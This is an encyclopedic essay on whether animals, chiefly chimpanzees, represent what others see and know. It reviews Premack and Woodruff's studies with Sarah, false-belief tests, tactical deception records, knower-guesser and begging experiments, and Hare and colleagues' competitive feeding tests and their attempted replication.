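# Theory of mind in animals: whether tracking what others know is evidence of mental states

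## What it means to track what another knows

Theory of mind, or mindreading, is the ability to represent another individual's mental states, such as what it sees, wants, knows or believes, and to use this to predict or influence what it does. Adult humans do this constantly. Researchers disagree about whether any other animal does, although many species behave as if they did. Butterfill, in *Tracking and Representing Others' Mental States*, counts scrub jays, ravens, goats, dogs, ring-tailed lemurs, monkeys and chimpanzees among the animals that vary their actions to suit what another individual sees, knows or wants. These animals might represent the other's mental state, or they might respond only to things that anyone could observe, such as where the other's head is pointing.

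Suppose two chimpanzees, a dominant male and a subordinate female, sit in rooms on opposite sides of a third room. The male will take any food he can see. Two bananas lie in the middle room, one in the open and one on the female's side of an opaque barrier, so she can see both and he can see only the first. Her door opens slightly before his, so she has to choose before he moves. She goes only to the banana behind the barrier. Hare, Call and colleagues set up contests of this kind in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), where "conspecifics" means members of the same species. The design is now called the competitive feeding test.

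Her choice can be explained in two ways. She may think that he cannot see the hidden banana, and that he will not go after food he cannot see. Or she may think that his gaze does not reach the hidden banana, and that he will not go after food his gaze does not reach. The first explanation credits her with a thought about his mind, while the second requires only some geometry and a rule of thumb. *Theory of mind in animals*, by Krupenye and Call, describes how an animal could acquire this rule by learning over its lifetime that others tend to pursue desirable things in front of them.

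Rearranging the room does not do much to separate the two explanations. If the barrier is transparent, the rival can see the banana through it, and his gaze also reaches it. If he turns his back, he sees neither banana and his gaze reaches neither. The two explanations make the same prediction each time, and not by coincidence. In *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, Buckner describes a method, taken from the philosopher Robert Lurz, for turning any explanation in which an animal attributes mental states into one in which it responds only to observable facts. The method takes the mental state that the animal supposedly attributes and identifies the observable facts that led to the attribution, since a chimpanzee has no other way of finding out what a rival sees. It then removes the mental state and keeps the facts. What remains will usually predict the same behaviour.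 Philosophers call this the logical problem, and they disagree about whether any experiment can get round it.

### Line of gaze and the use of cues

The second explanation relies on line of gaze, the unobstructed straight line from an individual's eyes to an object. Ben Phillips, in *The evolution and development of visual perspective taking*, treats this as a purely geometric relation. An opaque blindfold breaks it, but sunglasses do not. A blind animal can have a line of gaze to the same objects as an animal with perfect eyesight, so having a line of gaze to an object is not the same as seeing it. Buckner avoids the phrase "line of sight" because "sight" might suggest that somebody sees.

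Phillips proposes a minimum that the subordinate would have to grasp, beyond the geometry, to count as representing her rival's seeing. He calls it the headlamp conception. An animal with this conception understands that its rival is an agent, and that things in the agent's line of gaze affect him. If he sees food, he intends to get it, and if he sees a predator, he takes fright. The conception is crude because it doesn't cover a rival who looks straight at a banana and fails to notice it, or one who sees the banana but takes it for something else. Phillips regards understanding either case as a further achievement, which an animal could lack while still having some idea of what seeing is.

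Cue use, or behaviour-reading, means predicting others from observable facts about their bodies and surroundings, without representing mental states. It can be clever, since even recognising line of gaze requires an animal to treat many combinations of head direction, eye direction and object position as instances of one relation. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), who doubt that chimpanzees read minds, give the example in *Chimpanzee minds* of a chimpanzee that purses its lips and bristles its hair. Instead of storing every such episode separately, an onlooker can form the general category of a threat display, expect a charge to follow, and adjust its own behaviour in time, without needing the idea that the other chimpanzee is angry.

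### Tracking and representing

On either explanation, the subordinate tracks what her rival sees. An animal tracks another's mental state when its behaviour varies reliably with that state, whatever process produces the match. Butterfill defines tracking by the process, requiring that something in the tracker depend, and not by accident, on whether the other individual has the state. An animal can track what another sees by representing that state or by following the other's line of gaze. Following gaze works well enough among sighted animals with their eyes open, but an animal that relied on it alone would needlessly avoid a blind rival.

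Many experiments on animal mindreading measure tracking, that is, whether a change in what one animal sees, wants or believes affects another animal's choices. Researchers may infer from tracking that the second animal represents the first one's mental state, but Butterfill insists that such inferences are "never merely logical". They depend on comparing hypotheses about what goes on inside the second animal to see which best fits its behaviour.

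Tracking a mental state is hard to distinguish from representing it, because nobody, human or animal, observes another's mental states directly. Anyone who represents them relies on cues. *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"* (2013) compares this to how people represent toxicity. They do so through its effects on their senses, perhaps a bitter taste, but they still represent toxicity and not just the taste. Likewise, a chimpanzee might detect a rival's seeing from the rival's line of gaze and still represent seeing. If so, anyone who claims that she *merely* tracks her rival's seeing needs to explain what more representing it would require.

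Phillips proposes looking at what the animal can tell apart. If it cannot distinguish seeing from line of gaze and the other relations that usually go along with seeing, there is no reason to credit it with representing seeing. The ability to distinguish them is evidence that it does represent seeing, and the evidence gets stronger as the animal draws the distinction in more kinds of situation. This gives experimenters something to test, but it does not specify how much discrimination is enough, and theorists of mental content disagree widely about that.

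There is also more than one way to represent a mental state. Butterfill compares this to representing weight. One person might sort objects by whether she can move them, another by comparing them with each other, and a third might have learned Newtonian mechanics. All three represent weight, but they will make different mistakes. Similarly, an animal could have a working model of other minds that leaves out much of what human adults mean by "sees" or "thinks". So evidence that chimpanzees lack the adult human model would not show that they have no model of other minds.

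### What each state leads an observer to expect

Mental states are useful for predicting behaviour because different mental states lead to different behaviour. For example, the dominant chimpanzee might want a banana when there are two upturned buckets in the middle room, one on the left and one on the right.

The simplest case is tracking what another animal can see. If he can see a banana, he will head for it. If a keeper then puts the banana under the left bucket while the animal watches, and the animal's door closes for a few minutes, he can no longer see the banana when the door opens again. But he still knows where it is and will go directly to the left bucket. An observer who tracked only what he can see at that moment would not expect him to go anywhere in particular.

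If his door was shut the whole time, the rival does not know where the banana is. Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019) write in *Do non-human primates really represent others' ignorance?* that human adults expect ignorant people to get things wrong and sometimes to search for the information they lack. The rival might try either bucket, or look under both. With nothing to guide him, he would find the banana on his first try about half the time.

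The dominant animal has a false belief if he watches the keeper put the banana under the left bucket and the keeper then moves it to the right one while his door is closed. He will again go directly to the left bucket, but this time he will find nothing. The right bucket is therefore safe for the subordinate until he has looked under the left one, whereas it would be risky if he simply didn't know where the banana was. To exploit his mistake fully, she has to expect him to go to a particular wrong place, which requires more than expecting him not to know the right one.

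Philosophers divide mental states into factive and non-factive ones. An individual can be in a factive state only if its content is true. Nagel (2017), in *Factive and non-factive mental state attribution*, lists knowing, realising, noticing and seeing that something is the case as factive. Believing, expecting and assuming are non-factive, because their content can be false. In ordinary speech, "Alice thinks that she is late, but she is wrong" makes sense, while "Bob knows that he is late, but he is not late" sounds like a contradiction.

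The difference also affects how much an observer has to keep in mind. When the keeper moves the banana, the dominant no longer knows where it is, but he still believes it is in the old place, and that belief is now false. To treat him as knowing or not knowing where the banana is, the subordinate needs only her own picture of the room and some record of which parts of it he has had access to. To treat him as mistaken, she also needs a second picture that she takes to be wrong. Nagel argues on such grounds that factive states, such as knowledge, are easier to attribute, and that the hard step is attributing belief at all, whether true or false.

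True belief can be harder to track than knowledge, even though both send the rival to the correct bucket, because a belief can be true by luck. *Knowledge before Belief* (Jonathan Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues) describes a man who believes that he has a house key in his pocket. The key he is thinking of has fallen out, but a forgotten second key is in the other pocket. He is right that he has a key in his pocket, but most people would hesitate to say that he knows it. In an equivalent test for the chimpanzees, a keeper would remove the banana behind the closed door and later put a different one under the same bucket. The dominant would go there and find food. An observer who attributes beliefs would expect this, but one who attributes only knowledge would have no reason to.

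Tracking knowledge is also useful because others can know things the observer does not. If the subordinate cannot see the buckets but can see the dominant watching them as the keeper hides the banana, she could treat him as knowing *where* it is without knowing that herself, then learn its location by noting which bucket he goes to. He need not have found out by sight. Jonathan Phillips and his co-authors point out that knowledge can also come through hearing or touch, or through inference with no new perception, so an animal that represents knowledge represents something more general than what others see.

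### Two questions about the tracker

If an animal tracks what others know, one might conclude that it represents their mental states, or that it has mental states of its own, such as seeing, wanting and knowing. These two conclusions are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) gives the example of two chimpanzees that both know where some food is. The first can predict where the second will go from its own knowledge of the food's location, without considering what the second knows. A successful prediction is therefore not proof that the first chimpanzee attributes knowledge to the second, because its own knowledge is enough to make the prediction.

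If an animal does not read minds, the question of whether it has mental states of its own remains open. Even if the subordinate only follows line of gaze, she may still see the two bananas, want one of them, remember earlier fights and expect another if she makes the wrong choice. Povinelli and Vonk doubt that chimpanzees read minds, but they take it as common ground that the chimpanzee's mind contains mental representations. They dispute only whether these include representations of mental states as well as of behaviour. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal minds* (2018) accordingly describes the discussion of animal belief and the discussion of chimpanzee mindreading as separate waves of research.

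If an animal represents its rival as seeing something, then the animal itself has a representational state. Tracking alone does not settle whether an animal has such states. A phone that pauses a film when the viewer looks away tracks, in a sense, whether anyone is watching, but few people would credit it with a mind for that. Whether tracking is evidence of mental states depends on how the animal does it.

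Both questions would be easier to answer if the subjects could talk. A researcher can explain a task to a child and ask her where another person will look for a toy. With a chimpanzee, the researcher has to rely on its choices, movements and gaze, and mindreading and cue use often predict the same behavior. Language would also help define the question. Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling…*, observe that after decades of effort there is little agreement even on what it would mean for an animal without language to understand the concept of a mental state.

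## The first tests, 1978–1996

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the phrase "theory of mind" in "Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?" They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because an individual can use inferences about them to predict what others will do. Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. Researchers had tested her five days a week for ten years and taught her a simplified visual language. She had also watched a lot of television, which probably helped her follow the films in the experiment.

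Half a century earlier, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had put fruit out of chimpanzees' reach and watched how they got it. Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a chimpanzee, a person with a similar problem and had her pick the solution. They wanted to learn what she understood about the person rather than how well she could solve such problems herself.

### Sarah and the filmed problems

In each of the four thirty-second films, a man in a cage tried to reach bananas. The bananas hung from the ceiling, lay outside the bars, lay outside the bars with a box in the way, or lay behind a box loaded with cement blocks. The trainer paused the film near its end, gave Sarah two photographs and left the room so he could not give away the answer. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box to reach the ceiling. Sarah put her choice beside the television and rang a bell, and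 the trainer came back and told her whether she was right.

Sarah chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, compared with about 12 expected from guessing. All three mistakes came on the first three trials with the cement blocks, and she got the next three right. Köhler's chimpanzees had also struggled with this problem, perhaps because such strong animals see little reason to unload a box before moving it. She got all six trials right on each of the other problems, so the trainer's remarks during the test cannot have taught her much.

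Another set of films showed problems unrelated to food. A person struggled to get out of a locked cage, shivered beside a heater that had gone out, tried to play an unplugged phonograph, or tried to wash a floor with a hose that was not attached to the tap. Sarah matched these without error to photographs of a key, a burning roll of paper for lighting the heater, a plugged-in cord and an attached hose. Premack and Woodruff then gave her more similar options, showing the key intact, twisted or broken, and the paper unlit, burning or burnt out. She made one mistake in eight choices, picking the twisted key in a photograph so small that the twist was hard to see.

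Premack and Woodruff concluded that Sarah took the man to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They also considered several deflationary explanations, which account for apparent mindreading by simpler processes. For example, Sarah might have picked whichever photograph looked most like the film. To prevent this, they put the man, the bananas, the box, the blocks, the stick and the rope into every scene of the first set. In the second set, a key looked nothing like a person rattling the bars of a cage. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, thought some matching was still possible, since a horizontal stick was prominent both at the end of one film and in the photograph showing its solution.

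Sarah might also have been completing familiar sequences. She had often watched trainers light the heater and plug in the phonograph, but had never done either herself. Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and Boysen raised this possibility in the same year and, according to Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), presented data from their own chimpanzees suggesting that simple association was enough to solve such tasks. Premack and Woodruff admitted that their first experiment could not rule this out. Heyes later suggested that Sarah connected the heater with the colour of fire, which would lead her to the burning paper and away from the unlit and burnt-out rolls. But Heyes acknowledged that no single simple explanation accounts for all of Sarah's choices. Twenty years after the tests, Heyes still considered those choices arguably the strongest evidence for theory of mind in a non-human primate.

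A third explanation, which Premack and Woodruff called empathy, was that Sarah imagined herself in the man's place and chose what she would do there. If so, her choices should not depend on who the man was. They made new films with Keith, her favourite trainer, and a man they called Bill, whom she did not seem to like. Now she could choose between a solution and a bad outcome, such as the man falling over the box or lying on the floor under the cement blocks. She chose the solution for Keith on all eight trials, but for Bill on only two of eight. Some of the mishap photographs seemed to appeal to her in themselves, but when Premack and Woodruff controlled for this, she still chose bad outcomes for Bill on ten of twelve trials, and nine of those ten fitted the problem in the film.

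This result counts against the empathy explanation, but it also makes the original result harder to interpret. If Sarah chose what she would *like* to happen to Bill, she was not predicting what he would do, and she may not have been doing so in the earlier experiments either. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, complained that how to interpret each test depended on what Sarah thought her task was, which nobody knew.

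### Predicting others from one's own view

Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman independently saw a deeper problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the three philosophers worried that an animal can predict what another will do from its own view of the world, as long as that view is true and the other animal shares it. For example, if two chimpanzees both know where some food is, one can predict where the other will go from its own knowledge of where the food is.

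Sarah, for example, could see that the cage was locked and knew what keys are for, which was enough for her to choose the key. A man who also knew what keys are for would reach for one, so her choice would match his action even if she gave no thought to what he knew. As long as the man knew everything relevant that Sarah knew, testing her on new problems would show only that she was good at solving them.

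Premack and Woodruff guessed that chimpanzees would attribute wants more easily than knowledge. Bennett replied that an observer who relies on behaviour cannot separate the two, so testing only whether chimpanzees attribute wants would not avoid the difficulty. A man who wants bananas will climb onto a box only if he thinks the bananas are above it. If Sarah had no view about what he thought, she could not predict what he would do from the fact that he wanted the bananas.

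The remedy was to make the two views differ. Bennett suggested asking whether Sarah thought the man knew that *this* heater was unplugged, rather than whether she thought he knew that heaters need plugging in. While Sarah watched, an experimenter could turn a key when the man was looking away, or remove a box that a screen hid from him. Bennett argued that, with enough such variations, making the right predictions from behaviour alone would become "dauntingly complex", while making them from the man's beliefs would stay fairly simple. This is an argument from relative complexity, not a proof. It also depends on knowing what information the animal has, which Bennett said he did not know in Sarah's case.

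Bennett wanted to do away with the photographs as well. He proposed situations in which the chimpanzee's sensible choice depended on what somebody else was about to do. She would reveal her prediction while pursuing something she wanted, and nobody would have to guess what she took the task to be.

### The moved key

Dennett described a case with the same structure in *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a chimpanzee watches an experimenter use a key to open a locker full of bananas and then leave the key in box A. The chimpanzee then sees a second person, Sneaky Pete, move the key to box B before the experimenter comes back. If the chimpanzee attributes beliefs to the experimenter, it should expect him to look in box A, although it knows the key is in box B.

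The locker gives the experimenter a reason to want the key. He must not see the key being moved, or he will know where it is. The chimpanzee must see the move, or it will share his mistake. A chimpanzee that then relies on its own view of where the key is will wrongly expect him to go to box B. In Sarah's tests, predicting from her own view and predicting from the other person's had always led to the same photograph.

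In Dennett's case, the chimpanzee had no good way to show what it expected. Children can answer questions, so researchers first developed the test with them. Wimmer and Perner published their version in 1983 (abstract reprinted in *Theory of Mind*, an entry in PsychTable's online catalogue). Children aged three to nine followed two short stories in which a character put an object in one place and somebody moved it while the character was away. To answer correctly, the children had to assume that the character still believed the object was in its original place. This is now called a false-belief test, because the child has to expect another person to act on a belief that the child knows to be false.

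Baron-Cohen and colleagues (1985) took Wimmer and Perner's results as convincing evidence that an ordinary four-year-old can have an explicit theory of mind. They simplified the test for autistic children, and their version became standard. In it, Sally puts something away and leaves, and Anne moves it. The child has to say where Sally will look when she returns. Children usually start to pass such tests between the ages of four and six.

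A child can fail the Sally–Anne test for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child has to follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the move, and remember both the old place and the new one. An animal that failed a similar test might have the same trouble. Passing is not conclusive either, since an observer who had learned only that people go back to where they left things would also expect Sally to look where she left the object. The test does rule out correct predictions based only on the observer's own view of where the object is, as the philosophers had asked. Researchers needed decades to find a nonverbal version that apes could take.

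### Records of deception

Meanwhile, people who watched primates in groups were seeing behaviour that looked like an attempt to create false beliefs. In *Tactical deception in primates*, Whiten and Byrne (1988) set out to collect examples. They defined tactical deception as an animal's use of a normal act in an unusual context, where a familiar individual is likely to misread it to the actor's advantage. In one case, a baboon fleeing another suddenly stopped and scanned the horizon, as baboons do when they spot a predator or a rival group. Nothing was there, but the pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase.

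A single researcher might see only a few such events, so Whiten and Byrne sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists. They assembled 75 records, including a few from published work. In one, Hans Kummer watched a female hamadryas baboon spend twenty minutes shifting about two metres, still seated, until she was behind a rock. There she groomed a young male, which the group's leader often did not tolerate. From where he was resting, the leader could see her back and the top of her head but not her hands or the young male.

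Whiten and Byrne thought this record suggestive because the female had adjusted her position to what the male could see. A simpler rule, such as moving until she could no longer see him, would not have put her there. They were less impressed by a chimpanzee who covered his erection with his hands when an older male came round the corner, since the chimpanzee could have been following a rule about where to put his hands. They acknowledged that their collection included records that might not show deception at all. Kummer's only reason to doubt that the female's position was an accident was that she had moved so slowly.

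Heyes argued that records like these leave too many explanations open. She took the case of a female baboon who groomed a male until he lolled back, then snatched the antelope carcass he had been guarding. The timing might have been a coincidence. The female might have learned from many earlier thefts that she could get away with snatching food when its owner was lying down. Or she might have reasoned that a male on his back reacts slowly, which is a thought about his posture, not his mind. An observer who sees the theft once knows nothing about her earlier attempts, so cannot tell which explanation is right.

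Whiten and Byrne hoped that pooling records from independent observers would reveal patterns that no single record could. Heyes did not think this would help, because several animals might each have learned a different rule about when it is safe to steal. She accepted that primates often mislead each other, but thought a large collection would not show how they do it. Bennett noted a further limit of the collection in *Thoughts about Thoughts* (1988). In every case, the deceiver stood to gain some behaviour from the victim, and nobody had evidence of an animal that wanted to give another a false belief for its own sake.

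Woodruff and Premack had already tried to study deception in the laboratory. In their 1979 experiment, as Heyes describes it, four chimpanzees saw where a person hid food but could not reach it. A trainer in green would give them any food he found. When a trainer in white came in, they got the food only if he searched the wrong container. By the end of 120 trials, all four tended to indicate the right container to the trainer in green and a wrong one to the trainer in white. They might have meant to mislead him, but over that many trials they could also have learned that showing the food to a trainer in white got them none.

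### The knower and the guesser

Povinelli, Nelson and Boysen (1990) designed a test that did not depend on deception. In a knower–guesser test, the subject chooses between an informant who saw where food was hidden and one who did not. In Heyes's account, each trial began with a chimpanzee and two trainers in a room. One trainer, the guesser, left. The other, the knower, put food into one of four containers behind a screen, so the chimpanzee could see who hid the food but not where. The guesser then returned, and both trainers pointed, the knower always to the container with the food and the guesser always to one of the other three. The chimpanzee could then search one container.

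Two of the four chimpanzees quickly came to favour the knower's advice. They might have reasoned that the knower had seen where the food was, but they could also have learned to follow whoever stayed in the room, or whoever handled the food. To prevent the chimpanzees from relying on either rule, the experimenters had a third person hide the food while both trainers stood by, the guesser with a paper bag over his head. A chimpanzee that understood why the knower had been a better guide should have recognised that the guesser was a poor one because he could not see.

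Averaged over the 30 trials with the bag, the chimpanzees did about as well as they had in the last 50 trials of the original procedure. Povinelli and his colleagues concluded that the animals were modelling what other individuals could see. But when Povinelli went back to the data in 1994, he reported that the chimpanzees had done no better than chance at the start of the new phase. They had been rewarded throughout for following the knower, so they could have learned a new rule about avoiding people with bags on their heads.

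Despite their slow start, the chimpanzees may have had an idea of seeing and needed some trials to discover that it was relevant. But the bag was meant to show that they could apply what they understood to a new situation at once, and they did not. Povinelli came to accept that the experiment was not compelling evidence that chimpanzees connect seeing with knowing.

Tests of monkeys and children did not strengthen the evidence from chimpanzees. Rhesus monkeys failed to learn to follow the knower, but this may not mean that chimpanzees understand something monkeys don't. In the monkeys' version, the knower walked around the room after hiding the food, which made it harder to remember which trainer had been present. Four-year-old children did better than three-year-olds at a similar task, but the children who consistently chose the knower were no better than the others at answering a question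 about what the guesser could see after leaving the room. So even in children, success was doubtful evidence that they understood what the guesser had missed.

### Begging from people who cannot see

Povinelli had begun as an enthusiast for chimpanzee theory of mind, but his next large project made him one of its leading sceptics. In *What young chimpanzees know about seeing*, Povinelli and Eddy (1996) reported 15 studies of chimpanzees and preschool children. Each study used six or seven chimpanzees, all five or six years old and born within eight months of each other. Earlier researchers had typically used between one and four animals of very different ages.

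The task was simpler than choosing between informants. Chimpanzees beg by holding out a hand, and the experimenters had trained these animals to beg from a person for food. Each chimpanzee faced two trainers, only one of whom could see it, and received food if it begged from that one. In one condition, one trainer faced the chimpanzee and the other turned his back. In others, one trainer wore a blindfold over his eyes and the other over his mouth, or one had a bucket over his head and the other held a bucket on his shoulder.

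The chimpanzees begged from the person facing them and not from the one with his back turned. When a blindfold, bucket or screen blocked one trainer's view, they at first showed no preference for the trainer who could see. Their choices improved as the studies went on, and they eventually favoured a trainer who held the screen on his shoulder over one who held it in front of his face.

Heyes also lists several conditions without unfamiliar objects in which the chimpanzees never came to prefer the trainer who could see. They begged as readily from a trainer with closed eyes as from one with open eyes, and as readily from one with his hands over his eyes as from one with his hands on his cheeks. When both trainers had their backs turned and one looked over his shoulder at the chimpanzee, it did not favour him. In another condition, one trainer looked at the chimpanzee and the other looked up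 and to the side. The chimpanzees often followed the second trainer's gaze but still begged from the two at random.

Preschool children had passed the same tasks, but Povinelli and Eddy concluded that there was little evidence that young chimpanzees understand seeing as a mental event. In their view, the animals follow gaze and quickly learn rules about faces and eyes, but could do both without the idea that seeing is *about* something. They left open whether older chimpanzees might do better, whether chimpanzees might have their own idea of attention based on signs other than the eyes, and whether only humans understand seeing in this way.

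Critics replied that the task was a poor test of what chimpanzees know, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several of their objections. Chimpanzees more often compete for food than cooperate over it, so they may have little practice working out which of two helpful people can see them. The experimenters also had to train them to beg in the required way, and an animal that has learned that begging brings food may pay little attention to whom it begs from. Finally, the chimpanzees may not have known that people cannot see through buckets and blindfolds. The first two objections also apply to the trials with closed eyes, but the last does not.

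Heyes added that open and closed eyes look much alike from a distance, and that the hard trials were mixed with easy ones, so a chimpanzee could get plenty of food without making an effort on the hard ones. She therefore did not think the failures showed a lack of understanding, but she did not think success would have shown understanding either. If every chimpanzee had begged from the person with visible eyes on the first trial, the experimenters would have learned which cue the chimpanzees used but not why they used it, which is the logical problem again.

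Heyes proposed a different test, in which chimpanzees would first learn from their own experience which goggles they could see through. Hare and colleagues instead addressed the objection about cooperation. In 2000, they replaced the helpful humans with a dominant chimpanzee competing for the same food.

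## Chimpanzees competing for food, 2000–2007

Consistent with the objection about cooperation, chimpanzees had mostly failed laboratory tests that required them to cooperate with people. Kaminski and colleagues describe how many of the more promising observations from the wild involved competition. The new contests also needed no training, since chimpanzees compete over food all their lives.

### A barrier in front of the food

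Hare and colleagues first identified the dominant chimpanzee in each pair by putting out a single piece of food and seeing which one got it. The two then competed in a middle room about three metres square. Before each contest, the experimenters raised both doors slightly so that each chimpanzee could watch a person put out two pieces of food and see the other chimpanzee looking under its door.

The first few experiments were ambiguous. In one, a piece of food lay in an open doorway, where both chimpanzees could see it, and another lay half a metre away against the wall on the subordinate's side, where only she could see it. Subordinates got more of the food by the wall, but it was also harder for the dominant to reach. The main test removed this difference by putting both pieces at the same distance from the two animals. An upright barrier, about 20 by 25 centimetres, hid one piece from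 the dominant. On other trials both pieces were in the open or both were behind barriers.

Hare and colleagues recorded which piece the subordinate headed for before the dominant came in, and which pieces she ended up with. Subordinates favoured the hidden piece on both measures. Call (2001) reports in *Chimpanzee social cognition* that the result for food obtained was statistically significant in eight subordinates (P < 0.01). A difference at least that large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments if the barrier had no effect on who got which piece.

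Because the subordinate had a head start, she could not wait to see which way her rival moved and then go the other way. On some trials the experimenters also shut the rival's door while she chose, so she could not see which way he was facing or whether he was getting ready to run.

Hare and colleagues also tested the possibility that subordinates simply like to eat beside a barrier, or realise that it stands in the rival's way. They replaced the opaque barrier with a transparent one, which obstructs the rival just as much but lets him see the food. Ten subordinates showed no significant preference for the food behind it. Call stresses that these chimpanzees had never competed around transparent barriers, so they could not have learned how rivals behave near them.

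Finding no preference in ten animals is weaker evidence than finding one would be. The chimpanzees may have understood that the rival could see through the clear barrier, but they might instead like to eat under cover and not regard a clear sheet as cover. This control also does not resolve the logical problem, because the rival's line of gaze passes through a clear sheet too.

### What the rival had seen earlier

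In these experiments, the barrier blocked the rival's view when the subordinate had to choose. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (2001), Hare, Call and Tomasello asked whether subordinates also consider what a rival saw shortly before. They tested nine subordinates in 33 pairings with dominant animals. Two cloth bags stood two metres apart in the middle room. An experimenter outside used a pincer on a long pole to put one piece of fruit behind one of the bags, always on the subordinate's side. The bags were one metre from the dominant's door but two metres from the subordinate's, which gave the dominant an advantage if it knew where the fruit was.

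The subordinate always watched the hiding. What varied was the dominant's view of it:

- With an uninformed rival, the dominant's door stayed shut while the experimenter hid the fruit. In the matching control, the door was ajar and the dominant watched.
- With a misinformed rival, the dominant saw the fruit go behind one bag. The experimenter then shut the dominant's door and, five to ten seconds later, moved the fruit behind the other bag. In the matching control, the dominant watched the move as well.

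Every trial looked the same to the subordinate by the time she had to choose, with fruit behind a bag on her side and a closed door across the room. The dominant's door opened only when the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle room, or after 30 seconds if she stayed put. To keep her from relying on this head start, the experimenters mixed in trials in which the fruit lay in the open and both animals entered together.

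Subordinates got more fruit when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than when she had seen where it was. In each comparison, eight of the nine subordinates did better when the dominant lacked the information, and the ninth did equally well in both conditions. They also held back more often when the dominant had watched the fruit being hidden than when she had not. On some trials they spent the full 30 seconds in their own cage, staring at the closed door. Their success did not change over the four sessions, so they probably did not learn the right response during the experiment.

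How much fruit a subordinate gets depends partly on the rival, because a misinformed dominant may run to the empty bag and leave the fruit to the subordinate, whatever the subordinate expected. Whether the subordinate sets out before the dominant enters is better evidence of what she expects. That measure showed a clear difference between uninformed rivals and their controls. For misinformed rivals, six of seven animals held back more often when the dominant had seen the move, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.109). The experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees distinguish a rival who watched the hiding from one who did not, but weaker evidence that they allow for a rival whose information is out of date.

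Hare and colleagues considered whether subordinates might simply be frightened by a dominant staring at the fruit through a gap under the door, and keep away without thinking about what the dominant knows. They argued against this explanation because misinformed rivals had also stared during the hiding, yet subordinates went for the fruit more often than in the matching control. However, the difference in subordinates' approaches in that comparison was not statistically significant.

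Hare and colleagues had a better answer to the related idea that a dominant claims a spot by staring at it. In one of the 2000 experiments, they put food where the dominant could see it and the subordinate could not, and let the subordinate in first. Subordinates searched at random, so the dominant's behavior did not seem to draw them to the food or drive them away from it.

The experimenters then tried replacing the rival. Two dominants lived in adjoining cages on one side of the middle room, and only one of them watched the food being hidden. During a 90-second delay, the experimenters either swapped the two or left the one that had watched in place. They then raised the door a little to show the subordinate which dominant she was about to face. Eight subordinates had eight trials each. Seven got more food when facing the dominant that had not watched, including two that had not taken part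 in the earlier experiment, and the eighth did equally well against both.

The hiding was the same in both conditions, so subordinates could not have succeeded by responding to the order in which doors opened and food appeared. They apparently connected what had happened with a particular individual. But an ignorant newcomer was also less likely to find the food first, which could help explain why subordinates won more of it. Their approaches were weaker evidence than the amount of food they won. Five subordinates held back more often from the rival that had watched and one held back more often from the newcomer, which was not a significant difference.

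Hare and colleagues suggested that a subordinate may "rewind the tape", remembering what the rival could see during the hiding and acting as if the rival were looking at that scene now. A chimpanzee could do this without imagining how things look to the rival or understanding that others can have beliefs that differ from its own. The researchers did not take these results to show that chimpanzees have a human-like theory of mind.

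### Two hidden pieces

In a further experiment, subordinates chose between two pieces of fruit, one behind each of two bags. In one condition, the dominant had seen only one piece being hidden. In the other, it had seen both pieces put behind the same bag but had not seen the experimenter then move one behind the other bag. A subordinate that kept track of what the dominant had seen should have chosen the piece whose location the dominant did not know. Across 27 pairings, subordinates showed no significant preference for that piece in either condition.

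Hare and colleagues doubted that the chimpanzees lacked the ability. Dominants had started to follow subordinates to whichever bag the subordinates approached first, and did so on 34 per cent of trials. Eight female dominants did this often, and the two males never did. A subordinate gains little by choosing the piece the dominant has not seen if the dominant will follow her anyway. The chimpanzees may also have found it hard to remember what the dominant had seen during two separate hidings.

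Both explanations are plausible, but Hare and colleagues proposed them after the failure. The two-piece test would also have been a better check on the idea that dominants frighten subordinates. A subordinate could succeed with one piece of fruit by being more cautious whenever the dominant had been watching, but with two pieces she would have to know which one to be cautious about. Hare and colleagues acknowledged that a valid version of this test would strengthen their case.

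### A failed replication

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, repeated Hare and colleagues' experiments from 2000 with seven adult chimpanzees in Louisiana and came to the opposite conclusion. They objected to how Hare's team had scored the subordinates' choices. Two experimenters had watched each subordinate and agreed, when she was about halfway to the food, which piece she was heading for, but there was no video that anyone else could check. The Louisiana chimpanzees often walked over a piece of food on their way to the rival's door, and an observer could easily have counted this as choosing that piece.

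Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli filmed their trials and recorded which piece of food the subordinate first reached for or touched. They also recorded which pieces she kept, but did not treat this as evidence of what she preferred, because if her rival took the visible piece, only the hidden one was left for her.

In their version of the main test, subordinates again ended up with the hidden piece more often than the visible one. Their first reaches showed no such preference, with three of the six subordinates favouring the hidden piece and three the visible one. A barrier that concealed the food better did not produce a significant preference either, and subordinates now moved before the rival entered on only about half the trials. The experimenters suspected that the subordinates were too frightened of retaliation, so they let each one stay behind a transparent door and reach for the food through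 a hole. Subordinates then reached on 97 per cent of trials, often after a long hesitation, but still did not favour the hidden piece.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli proposed another reason why some chimpanzees might choose food behind a barrier. Low-ranking animals may learn to avoid food in the open and feed beside walls and other structures, because dominant animals tend to take whatever is most visible. To test this, the experimenters turned the barrier sideways so that both animals could fully see the food beside it. A subordinate that cared about what its rival could see should then have lost interest in that food.

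Five of the six subordinates reached for the food beside the sideways barrier more often than for food in the open. When the barrier hid the food from the rival, four preferred the food behind it. The preference for the sideways barrier narrowly missed statistical significance, and it was weaker when the experimenters repeated the test. In a final experiment with one piece of food, the experimenters measured how long subordinates took to move it. The averages ranged from 63 to 82 seconds and did not differ significantly whether the food was in the open, behind an opaque barrier, behind a clear one or beside a sideways one.

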